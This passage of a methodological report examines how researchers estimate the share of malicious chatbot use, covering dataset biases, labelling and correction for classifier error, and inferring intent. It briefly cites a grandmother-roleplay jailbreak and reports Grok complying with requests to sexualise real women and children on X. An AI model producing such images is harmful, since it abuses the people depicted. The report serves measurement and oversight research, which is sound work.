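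Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, used the English conversations in this collection to study hostility towards chatbots. OpenAI's flags or their own list of hostile phrases marked 4.96% of user messages, and 37.4% of the marked messages were exact copies of earlier ones. Harassment rates differed thirteenfold between models. Most of that difference was present in users' first messages, before the model had replied, which is consistent with different models attracting different people. After correcting for wrong flags, they estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the chatbot itself, for example by insulting it or pressing it to drop its rules. Insulting a program isn't an attempt to hurt a person, so even this smaller figure doesn't measure malicious intent. Zeng and colleagues also warn against applying their rates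 to ordinary chatbot use.

A different problem with more recent WildChat data is that many addresses may not represent separate users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a version that runs to July 2025. After removing 3,099 addresses that had produced 677,000 conversations, it still had 2.5 million conversations from 1.83 million addresses. That is 1.4 conversations per address, compared with about five in the 2024 release. The paper also reports huge spikes in daily traffic, some of which wasn't conversation, and treats its results about individual users with caution. A count of malicious "users" in this version could easily be a count of addresses that a few programs had cycled through.

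Estimates of malicious use based on WildChat also depend on which conversations a study removed first. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before drawing its sample of 100,000. That makes sense in a study of how chatbots fail ordinary users, but it means the sample can't be used to argue that malice is rare.

### Conversations that users published

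The security company Knostic found much less misuse. *An Analysis of the Uses and Risks of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Aharon, 2025) examined 13,455 conversations from public archives such as ShareGPT, where people post their chats with ChatGPT. About 80% concerned learning and education. Knostic's software, which relied on keywords and context, found no violation in 99.06% of the conversations. The remaining 0.94%, roughly 126 conversations, included 49 about violence, mostly in a historical or scientific context, and 32 about illegal activity, many of them hypothetical. There was one jailbreak, in which the user addressed the chatbot as a dead grandmother and asked how to make an explosive.

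Published chats may be unrepresentative because people choose which ones to share. A student may post a good explanation of calculus, but a fraudster gains nothing by posting the chat in which he wrote his scam. Aharon suggests that people share what makes them look clever and responsible, and that the worst conversations probably stay private.

Zhao and colleagues compared datasets and found that OpenAI's tool flagged 0.16% of user messages in ShareGPT and 6.05% in WildChat, nearly forty times the rate. Part of the gap is due to WildChat's unusual visitors. But ShareGPT's users could also read a finished conversation before deciding whether to share it, whereas WildChat's users agreed to publication before they typed anything. One would therefore expect archives like ShareGPT to show almost no misuse, even if misuse were many times more common in private chats.

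For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through shared links. They found the links by searching the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of user messages, ranging from 1.3% on Perplexity to 4.0% on Grok. People often post such links on Reddit, Discord and X, and some may do so to show off a successful jailbreak.

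| Collection | Who is in it | User messages flagged by OpenAI's tool | Probable effect on a count of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Anonymous visitors to a free chatbot | 6.05% | Too much erotica, perhaps too little serious crime |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People trying out models | 3.65% (English only) | Too many provocations and copied jailbreaks |
| ShareChat | People who created a public link | 2.9% | Too little of what people hide |
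| ShareGPT | People who posted ChatGPT conversations | 0.16% | Far too little of what people hide |

(OpenAI has changed the tool over the years, so small differences between the rows mean little.)

Some people published their chats without fully realising it. ChatGPT used to have an option that let search engines find a shared conversation, and in *ChatGPT Leaks*, Sanganeria (2025) doubted that every user had understood it. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) analysed 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini to find out how much private information they exposed. Chats like these could be useful for studying malice because people who don't expect strangers to read their words have less reason to censor them.

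But these users never agreed to take part in research, and they may have written about their health or named their relatives. A researcher who copies the chats also preserves them after the user has deleted the link. Researchers who study privacy leaks can argue that they need this material and that their findings may protect the people concerned. That argument is much weaker for an estimate of malice, because even leaked links contain only conversations that somebody wanted to share.

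### Counting Grok's images on X

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X. A user can reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to change it, and both the request and the new image appear publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress women in photos or put them in bikinis, and several groups counted the results.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, is based on 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January. A Google model classified 53% of them as showing people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis. A manual check of 100 images gave similar results.

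Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and reviewed a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

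The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated about three million from a random sample of 20,000 images over an eleven-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, and that the organisation applied this share to the total of 4.6 million images. The estimate is higher than the newspaper's partly because it includes men and children, and the definition covers anyone in swimwear or underwear. The organisation also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means that total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

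Sources differ on another widely repeated figure, from the researcher Genevieve Oh. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, citing Bloomberg, gives as many as 6,700 an hour over a 24-hour period. The hourly figure is almost certainly right, because 1.8 million images in nine days is about 8,300 an hour.

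The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), another non-profit, looked at a single hour on 7 January. Its *Grok'd* classed 98% of the requests about women as sexualised. But CIR searched X by keyword and collected only about 1,600 requests, at a time when Grok was posting about 20,000 images an hour on average. The 98% therefore can't be taken as a share of all requests.

X limited image generation to paying subscribers in early January and then announced a ban on editing real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou studied the following weeks in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). They sampled Grok's public replies at random times and collected 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image they could still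 retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as suspicious. A human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the full sample, the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding 57 requests in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves, the share is 2.94%.

| Who counted | Dates | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
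| Bouchaud | 25 Dec – 1 Jan | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 Dec | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | Images of people in minimal clothing | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb – 27 Mar | Confirmed requests that Grok carried out | 2.94–3.05% |

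The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. The January counts were based on the images alone, while Fontana and colleagues also required an explicit request. Abuse therefore did not necessarily fall from 53% to 3%. Their figure also excludes requests that Grok refused. Another 1,436 image conversations were missing their pictures, perhaps because X or the user had deleted them. If all of those were abusive too, the share would be 5.8%.

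Of all this evidence, the January figures come closest to showing a harmful majority. For several days, about half of the images that Grok posted on X were sexualised, and thousands of requests an hour must have led to them. But these figures are shares of the images that one public account posted during a craze. Bouchaud also classified 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that at least a quarter asked for an image. If about half of those requests led to pictures of people in minimal clothing, such requests made up about 13% of the mentions, or a little more. The choice of denominator matters even more in the spring data. The 1,526 confirmed cases are 3% of the image conversations, but only 0.07% of the two million Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected.

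A share of images, like a share of messages, doesn't show the share of users. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, and roughly 10,600 of the images showed people in minimal clothing. Those images could have come from all of the users or from a small group of them.

Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 cases to 839 people, or 4.2% of those who had asked Grok for images. Nine of them were responsible for a fifth of the cases, about 34 each. But most of the 839 appeared only once, so the share of users is higher than the share of conversations despite the heavy offenders. The true share of users may be higher still, because the sample included only some of each person's requests. The sample covers people who asked for images in public after X had tightened its rules, and they may differ a good deal from people who talk to Grok in private.

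These are mainly counts of harmful use. A woman who finds a sexualised picture of herself under her own photo is harmed whether the man who requested it meant to humiliate her or just thought it was funny. The images alone don't show how many requesters had each motive.

They also show only what happened in public. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app would still produce images far more explicit than those it made on X, including full nudity. Outsiders can't count those images, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the abuse stopped in January and how much moved to the website and app.

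### Legal access and donated conversations

Fontana and colleagues first asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts special duties on very large platforms and search engines. X declined. The researchers then collected data through ten accounts created for the purpose, and they acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research on such images by the organisation AlgorithmWatch.

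*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains the two ways researchers can get data under Article 40 of the act. Under Article 40(12), researchers, including those at non-profits, can request data that is already publicly accessible on the service. Fontana and colleagues tried this route. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can request non-public data if they need it to study "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or threats to public security.

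The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under this part of the law, according to DW. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so as of early December researchers can't yet rely on the new duties. The law also covers Grok's public posts because they appear on X.

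It may still be unclear in January what researchers can demand. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and designated it as a search engine, but Vermeulen and Lemoine note that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience there. They think OpenAI may have to treat the ordinary chat function as a related system when it assesses risks, but the question is unsettled. Either way, Article 40(12) will do little to help researchers study malicious use, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. Vetted researchers could use Article 40(4) to request more useful data, such as the number of accounts that OpenAI leaves out of its own usage studies, without reading any chats.

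Users can also give researchers their conversations, which is known as data donation. Volunteers download their chat history and hand it over, or install a plug-in that passes on their chats, such as ShareLM, which Yan and colleagues mention. Donation has two advantages over WildChat. The conversations come from the chatbots people normally use, and researchers can follow one person over months and ask what they were trying to do.

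The weakness of donated chats is that people can refuse to donate, or delete their worst conversations first. The bounds for users missing from a provider's sample apply here too, but they are usually much wider. If only a fifth of the people invited donate complete histories, and 0.5% of those donors show malicious intent, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.1% to 80.1%. Most people who refuse surely just want privacy, but the donated chats can't show how many are hiding malicious use.

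## Labelling conversations and correcting for error

To decide which conversations are harmful, researchers usually have people label a small sample and a classifier label the rest. They write a codebook that defines each category, measure how often the human labellers agree, and test the classifier against the human labels. Then they run the classifier on everything and correct the resulting share for the errors they found. When harm is rare, a small error at any of these steps can be larger than the share they are trying to measure.

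### Writing the codebook

A one-sentence definition of harassment leaves most of the hard cases to whoever applies it. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe the much longer codebooks they wrote at the technology company Cisco. The harassment codebook has more than 300 lines and gives the conditions for applying the label, the steps for reaching a decision, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The codebooks exclude fiction without a real target, hostility towards the chatbot and dual-use questions about computer security.

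Each conversation gets two labels per category, one for intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) and one for content (harmful material in the conversation). Only the intent label applies if a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to be abusive, only the content label applies. Counting malicious users requires the intent label, which a classifier that gives only one label per conversation can't supply.

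To test how much the wording matters, Berlin and Swanda had one model apply six definitions of each category to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. For non-violent crime, pairs of definitions produced different labels for between 209 and 587 of every 1,000 conversations. For hate speech, which is easier to define in a sentence, they produced different labels for 3 to 20. Ordinary traffic has far fewer borderline cases, so the labels would differ less often there. But it also has far fewer harmful cases, so different labels for a few conversations per thousand could still double an estimate.

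### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement makes labellers look better than they are when harm is rare. Two people who each pick 1% of conversations at random and call them harmful will agree on 98% of the total. Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

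Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people read 1,050 prompts with a chatbot's answers and decide whether each answer complied with a malicious request. They agreed on 92.6% of the pairs. One marked 161 answers as harmful and the other 103. Because both marked most answers as not harmful, they would have agreed on about 78% of the pairs by chance, and kappa was 0.66. These figures imply that 93 answers were marked harmful by both people and 171 by at least one. Harmful answers made up 15.3% of the sample according to one person and 9.8% according to the other, before any classifier was involved.

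The paper also reports a kappa of 0.85, adjusted for rare labels. This is twice the observed agreement of 92.6%, minus one, so it adds no new information. The ordinary kappa is a more useful warning when estimating a small share.

Borderline cases are even harder to label. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), several people rated 225 prompts taken from those that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Kappa was 0.55, though people who disagreed usually differed by only one step on a four-point scale. According to a blog post about the ChatGPT usage study, Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on only 149 WildChat conversations, and kappa between the human labellers was 0.46 for a message's topic and 0.13 for whether the user seemed satisfied. Given such low agreement about satisfaction, people will presumably also struggle to agree on whether a user means harm.

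Language models can label conversations more consistently than people. When three people applied Berlin and Swanda's full codebook for non-violent crime, they disagreed about intent in 30% of the HarmBench conversations, while three models from different companies disagreed in 8.4%. The people tended to put a conversation in a neighbouring category, or to react to a death threat without checking that it had an identifiable target. But models that agree may all be making the same mistake. Most of the remaining disagreements between models on WildChat were ambiguous cases in which the label depended on how suspicious of the user the labeller was to begin with, and a longer codebook can't easily resolve these.

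### From flags to prevalence

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of truly harmful conversations that it flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. Let π be the true prevalence of harmful conversations. The classifier flags a fraction Se of the harmful ones, which adds Se·π to the flagged rate. It also wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, which make up 1 − π of the total. So:

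flagged rate = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Take a million conversations of which 0.5% are harmful, and a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 9,950 | 13,950 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 985,050 | 986,050 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations, but there are 199 harmless conversations for every harmful one. As a result, it flags 1.395% of all conversations, nearly three times the true harmful share of 0.5%, and only 29% of the flags are correct.

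These error rates are realistic. The best classifier Mishra and colleagues tested was a version of Meta's Llama Guard that they trained further on their own labels. It caught 87.6% of the harmful answers, and about three quarters of its flags were correct. Harmful answers made up 3.6% of that test, which implies a specificity of about 98.9%. If only 0.5% had been harmful, 29% of its flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

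To get from the flagged rate back to the prevalence, collect the terms in π, which gives flagged rate = (1 − Sp) + π(Se + Sp − 1), and solve:

π = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language models' labels in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same formula. In the example, the correction gives (0.01395 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00395 ÷ 0.79 = 0.5%.

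Lee and colleagues show that classifier errors make the uncorrected rate too high when the true share is below (1 − Sp) ÷ (2 − Se − Sp) and too low when it is above. For the classifier in the example, the turning point is about 4.8%. If 60% of conversations were harmful, it would flag 48.4% of the total. With a classifier this accurate, false flags could obscure a small amount of harm, but a harmful majority would still produce a high flagged rate.

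### How fragile the correction is

The formula gives the right answer only with accurate values for sensitivity and specificity, and when harm is rare, the specificity must be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. Every row below starts from the same flagged rate of 1.395%.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.6% | Below zero |
| 80% | 98.7% | 0.12% |
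| 80% | 99.0% | 0.50% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 1.13% |
| 70% | 99.0% | 0.57% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.44% |

Raising the specificity from 98.7% to 99.5% multiplies the estimate by nine, while a 20-point change in sensitivity moves it by only 0.13 points. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with false flags at the image-sharing site Pinterest, where the team estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks the rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of its detections are false. The team therefore writes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false flags, and treats a sudden rise in measured violations as suspect until somebody has checked it.

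People have to label a lot of harmless conversations to pin the specificity down. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, where F is the flagged rate, n the number of conversations the classifier sorted, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations that people labelled to test it:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

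In the example, the first term is tiny because n is a million, and the last is tiny because π² is 0.000025, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the middle term. With 1,000 harmless conversations labelled, the 95% margin on the specificity is about 0.6 points either way, wide enough to cover every specificity in the table. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points requires labelling about 38,000 harmless conversations. Even then, the prevalence could range from roughly 0.37% to 0.63%.

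The choice of human labeller can matter as much as the number of labels. Mishra and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label their full set of 41,944 answers, and it marked 3.66% as harmful. Two people also labelled a sample, and neither was obviously wrong. The agreement figures imply that the model's specificity was 97.2% if the first person was right and 92.7% if the second was. The corrected prevalence is about 1.0% in the first case and below zero in the second. This is only an illustration, because the sample had about four times the share of harmful answers found in the full set, and the model's error rates may differ between the two.

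A result below zero means that false flags could account for every flag. The usual practice is to report it as zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. The model got 91 of the 94 examples used to measure specificity right, so the study set any flagged rate below 3.2% to zero. With the same cut-off, a study of malicious use would report zero even if 2% of conversations were harmful and the model flagged only those. A reported zero therefore doesn't show that harmful use is absent, because the test can't detect it at that level.

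Low sensitivity can also make results falsely reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and found only about a fifth of the kinds of failure. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a prevalence from zero flags. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is near zero, because the formula divides by it. An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts with the share of harmful cases that people found in a sample, then adds the difference between the classifier's flagged rate on the whole collection and its rate on that sample. This often gives a narrower range, but Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the sample differs from the collection.

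False flags distort estimates even more when analysts count flagged users instead of flagged messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another. A harmless user who sends 26 messages a week then has a 23% chance of at least one flag that week, and the chance passes one half after 69 messages. An analyst who counted everyone with at least one flag as malicious could classify most users that way within three weeks, even if none were malicious. Real errors cluster on certain topics, so they would affect fewer people, but the flagged share of users would still rise over time.

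### Sampling for rare cases

Labellers working through a simple random sample will spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations, such as those about recipes or homework. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 10,000 conversations contain about 50 harmful ones, and at 0.01% they contain about one. It's more efficient to oversample conversations that a classifier has flagged and then give each of them less weight in the total.

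In the example, a team with time for 10,000 conversations might read 2,000 of the 13,950 flagged ones and 8,000 of the 986,050 others. Each flagged conversation in the sample stands for about seven, and each unflagged one for about 123. The team would expect to find about 573 harmful conversations among the flagged ones and eight among the rest. Weighting the counts accordingly gives 573 × 7 + 8 × 123, or roughly 5,000 in a million, which is the correct 0.5%. If the team forgot the weights, it would report 581 in 10,000, or 5.8%. If it read only the flagged conversations, it would report 0.4% and would not know that the classifier had missed a fifth of the harmful conversations.

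This method doesn't need the Rogan–Gladen correction, because the classifier only helps to choose which conversations people read. The method's weakness is the small number of harmful cases in the unflagged group. If people had by chance found four or fourteen instead of eight, the estimate would have been 0.45% or 0.57%.

Dobi and colleagues do something similar every day. Their system is more likely to select an item if it has had many views or if Pinterest's safety models rate it as risky, and the estimate then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the three policy areas they report, this raised the share of violating items in the sample six- to elevenfold. A language model does most of the labelling, so its errors still matter. People check a random part of the same sample, which means that the measured error rates apply to the content whose prevalence the company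 wants to know. (The company keeps the prevalence figures themselves confidential.)

Error rates from a specially chosen test set may not carry over in this way. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a model's labels for risk factors in chatbot answers matched one person's in 92.4% of 2,959 judgments. But the researchers had chosen the answers so that rare risks would appear often enough, and they caution that the figure measures agreement on that selection, not accuracy in general.

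Sometimes people check a random sample of conversations and find no malicious use. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is roughly 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. If there are no cases in 3,000 conversations, the upper limit is about 0.1%.

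In the example, 0.1% of the 986,050 unflagged conversations is nearly 1,000, about as many harmful conversations as the classifier actually missed. Finding no harmful conversations in a sample of 3,000 would therefore be just compatible with the classifier missing a fifth of them all. The rule also assumes that the people reading the sample would recognise a harmful conversation.

### Anthropic's check on its own classifiers

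Providers rarely publish the sensitivity or specificity of their enforcement classifiers. The closest evidence for Claude comes from Tamkin and colleagues, who used Clio, Anthropic's clustering tool. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample from Claude.ai was, from 1 to 5. Then they compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures broadly agreed about which kinds of conversation were concerning.

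The clusters where they disagreed are more informative. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because these contain the kind of personal details that also appear when someone is tracking a person. They also flagged ordinary programming questions about security or networks, and the combat statistics of characters in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game in which players list weapons, attacks and damage. Counting flags would therefore have wrongly included job applicants and gamers as suspected abusers.

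The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", and 31% in one about unconstrained role play with sensitive themes. Some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable, so these percentages aren't sensitivities. They also concern sexual and violent fiction, so they are weak evidence of how often the classifiers catch fraudsters or stalkers.

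For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's rating as the truth. They had some grounds for this, since people had rated 200 conversations on the same scale and the rank correlation with the model's ratings was 0.84. But half of those conversations were picked because the safety system had flagged them, and a high correlation is easier to get from a sample with many alarming conversations than from ordinary traffic. The correlation would also stay the same if the model rated every conversation one point too high, an error that would greatly change a prevalence estimate. And if the model and the classifiers both miss a carefully worded scam, the comparison counts it as agreement. The comparison was a good way to find faults in the classifiers, but it doesn't provide the two numbers the correction needs.

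### How well language models label harm

Newer models label conversations better than the Claude of 2024 did, provided they have detailed instructions. Berlin and Swanda compared models' labels on WildChat with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Given only a paragraph of definition, the models disagreed with Opus on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the model and category. Given the full codebook, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3. Small models did worse. When GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus disagreed under the full codebook, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation in 93% of cases. For instance, it treated fictional characters as real targets and mistook people who were wasting scammers' time for criminals. Small models are the cheapest way to label millions of chats, but their false flags push up estimates of malicious use.

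In tests by Mishra and colleagues, only 5% to 50% of the flags from ready-made safety classifiers were correct before further training. This is partly because the classifiers were built for other definitions of harm, and several judge only the request. About half of the prompts in the collection were labelled malicious, but fewer than 4% of the answers complied with a malicious request. Using prompt labels to estimate harmful use, or answer labels to estimate malicious intent, could therefore make the estimate wrong by a factor of more than ten.

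Most of this evidence is in English, and labelling is less reliable in many other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which AI safety institutes and other government bodies put translated prompts to two chatbots in ten languages. A third model and human annotators both judged whether the answers were acceptable. The model's labels differed from the human ones in more than 5% of cases in six of the languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. Most often, the model had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The test covered chatbots' answers, so error rates for users' requests could be different, and most languages had only a few annotators.

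*IndicSafe* (2026) tested 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgments on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably because chatbots answer differently in each language, but the study also found excessive flagging of political topics and failures to flag unsafe text. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), recent moderation models cover as many as 119 languages, but much of their training data is machine-translated from English. Models also have trouble with subtle harm that depends on local context.

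Tamkin and colleagues tested how accurately Clio sorted artificial, harmless conversations by topic in 15 languages. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Across all languages, it was 94% on these conversations but 84% on artificial conversations about harmful topics, a drop they attributed partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material.

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes the same error rates for every conversation, so differences between languages can distort it badly. Suppose a fifth of the million conversations are in languages where the specificity is 97%, and it is 99% in the rest. The flagged rate rises from 1.4% to 1.8%. A researcher who had tested the classifier only in English would estimate a prevalence of 1.0%, twice the true figure, and would probably conclude that speakers of the other languages were more malicious. Measuring the error rates separately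 in each language would fix this, but it would take 38,000 harmless conversations per language, which few research teams could manage.

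## Judging intent from what users write

People with very different purposes often write the same thing, so the content of conversations alone can't show how many users are malicious. Even a classifier that labelled every conversation correctly by content would measure only the share with questions about topics such as fraud, poisons or network security.

Someone who gets a text message promising easy money may paste it into ChatGPT and ask whether it is a scam. Dreazen (2025), in *Event Recap*, reports that Jack Stubbs, who investigates misuse at OpenAI, did this with a message from a Cambodian number. The conversation contains a scammer's exact words, so a perfect detector of scam text would flag it, even though the user was protecting himself.

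Malicious users' requests can look ordinary. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI's October threat report, describes a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, whose staff used ChatGPT to produce fraudulent content but also to write work schedules and internal announcements and to assign desks and dormitory places. Most requests from scammers were for simple tasks such as translation. Hackers also made innocent-looking requests, partly because ChatGPT refused the openly malicious ones. One Russian-speaking malware developer asked for pieces of code that have legitimate uses, and OpenAI thinks the developer then put them together elsewhere.

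OpenAI places "a meaningful share" of the threat activity it sees in this "gray zone", but doesn't give a number. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also reports that scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. An honest job applicant writing in a second language wants the same help. Investigators selected these cases, so the cases show that some malicious users write this way, but not how often.

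### Who asks how a scam works

Consider the question "How does a romance scam work?" A fraudster might want a script to follow. Other people might be worried about a widowed father, or have just watched a documentary. The share of senders who are malicious depends on how many users of each kind there are and how likely each kind is to ask. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines these quantities. Let *m* be the share of users who are malicious (here, fraudsters), *a* the share of them who ask the question in a given month, and *b* the share of everyone else who ask it:

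malicious share of senders = m·a ÷ [m·a + (1 − m)·b]

Suppose 0.5% of a million users are fraudsters, and 20% of the fraudsters and 1% of the other users ask the question. Then 1,000 fraudsters and 9,950 other people ask it. Fraudsters are twenty times as likely to ask, but they make up only 9.1% of those who do. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one or two of the assumptions. All the inputs are illustrative.

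| Fraudsters among users (m) | Fraudsters who ask (a) | Others who ask (b) | Fraudsters asking, per million users | Others asking, per million users | Malicious share of senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,950 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 1% | 200 | 9,990 | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 995 | 50.1% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 50 | 49,750 | 0.1% |

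The third row would suit a more specialised question, such as how fraudsters get victims' money past a bank's checks, which few other people have reason to ask. In the fourth, both groups are equally likely to send the request, as they might be with a translation, so the request is no evidence of the sender's intent. The last row may be the most realistic for romance scams, because a working fraudster already knows how his scam works, while many other people have read about it in the news. In that case, someone who asks is *less* likely than the average user to be a fraudster.

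The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a sender is malicious equal the odds for users in general multiplied by a/b. If 0.5% of users are malicious, the starting odds are 1 to 199, so most senders of a request are malicious only if malicious users are more than 199 times as likely as others to send it. Few dual-use requests can meet that condition.

The result depends just as much on the share of users assumed to be fraudsters. If 60% of users were fraudsters, and 20% of them and 1% of the others asked, 96.8% of the senders would be malicious. A reader who already believes that most users mean harm will therefore suspect nearly everyone who asks, and will find no reason in the wording of the question to think otherwise. The number of people asking might change the reader's mind, since 12.4% of all users would ask, compared with 1.1% in the first row. But no one can draw a conclusion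 from that number without knowing *a* and *b*.

*a* and *b* play the same role as sensitivity and 1 − specificity in the Rogan–Gladen correction, but they are harder to estimate because labellers would have to know which users were malicious, and they often can't tell from the text. The chat histories of known fraudsters could give a rough value for *a*, though those who get caught may ask more incriminating questions than those who don't. Surveys could help estimate *b*, as some have asked people why they try to get round a chatbot's rules.

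### OpenAI's scam-checking ratio

OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 threat report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. Because three to one is the maximum ratio, scammers account for at least a quarter of the two uses combined.

It isn't clear what the ratio measures. OpenAI's newsletter from the previous month, *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, counts three people protecting themselves for each attempt by a scammer. Dreazen's account of a talk by Stubbs compares "interactions" with attempts. Scripps News dropped "up to" and narrowed the comparison from any use for scams to use for creating them, which would exclude the dormitory lists.

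The newsletter also gives a figure of about 15 million scam-checking messages a month. If the ratio is between numbers of messages, scammers sent at least 5 million a month. ChatGPT handled about 78 billion messages a month at the rate Chatterji and colleagues reported for July 2025, so 5 million would be about 0.006%. The number of scammers can't be calculated without knowing how many messages each one sends. Five million messages a month could come from fewer than 900 people sending 1,300 a week each, or from 5 million people sending one a month each.

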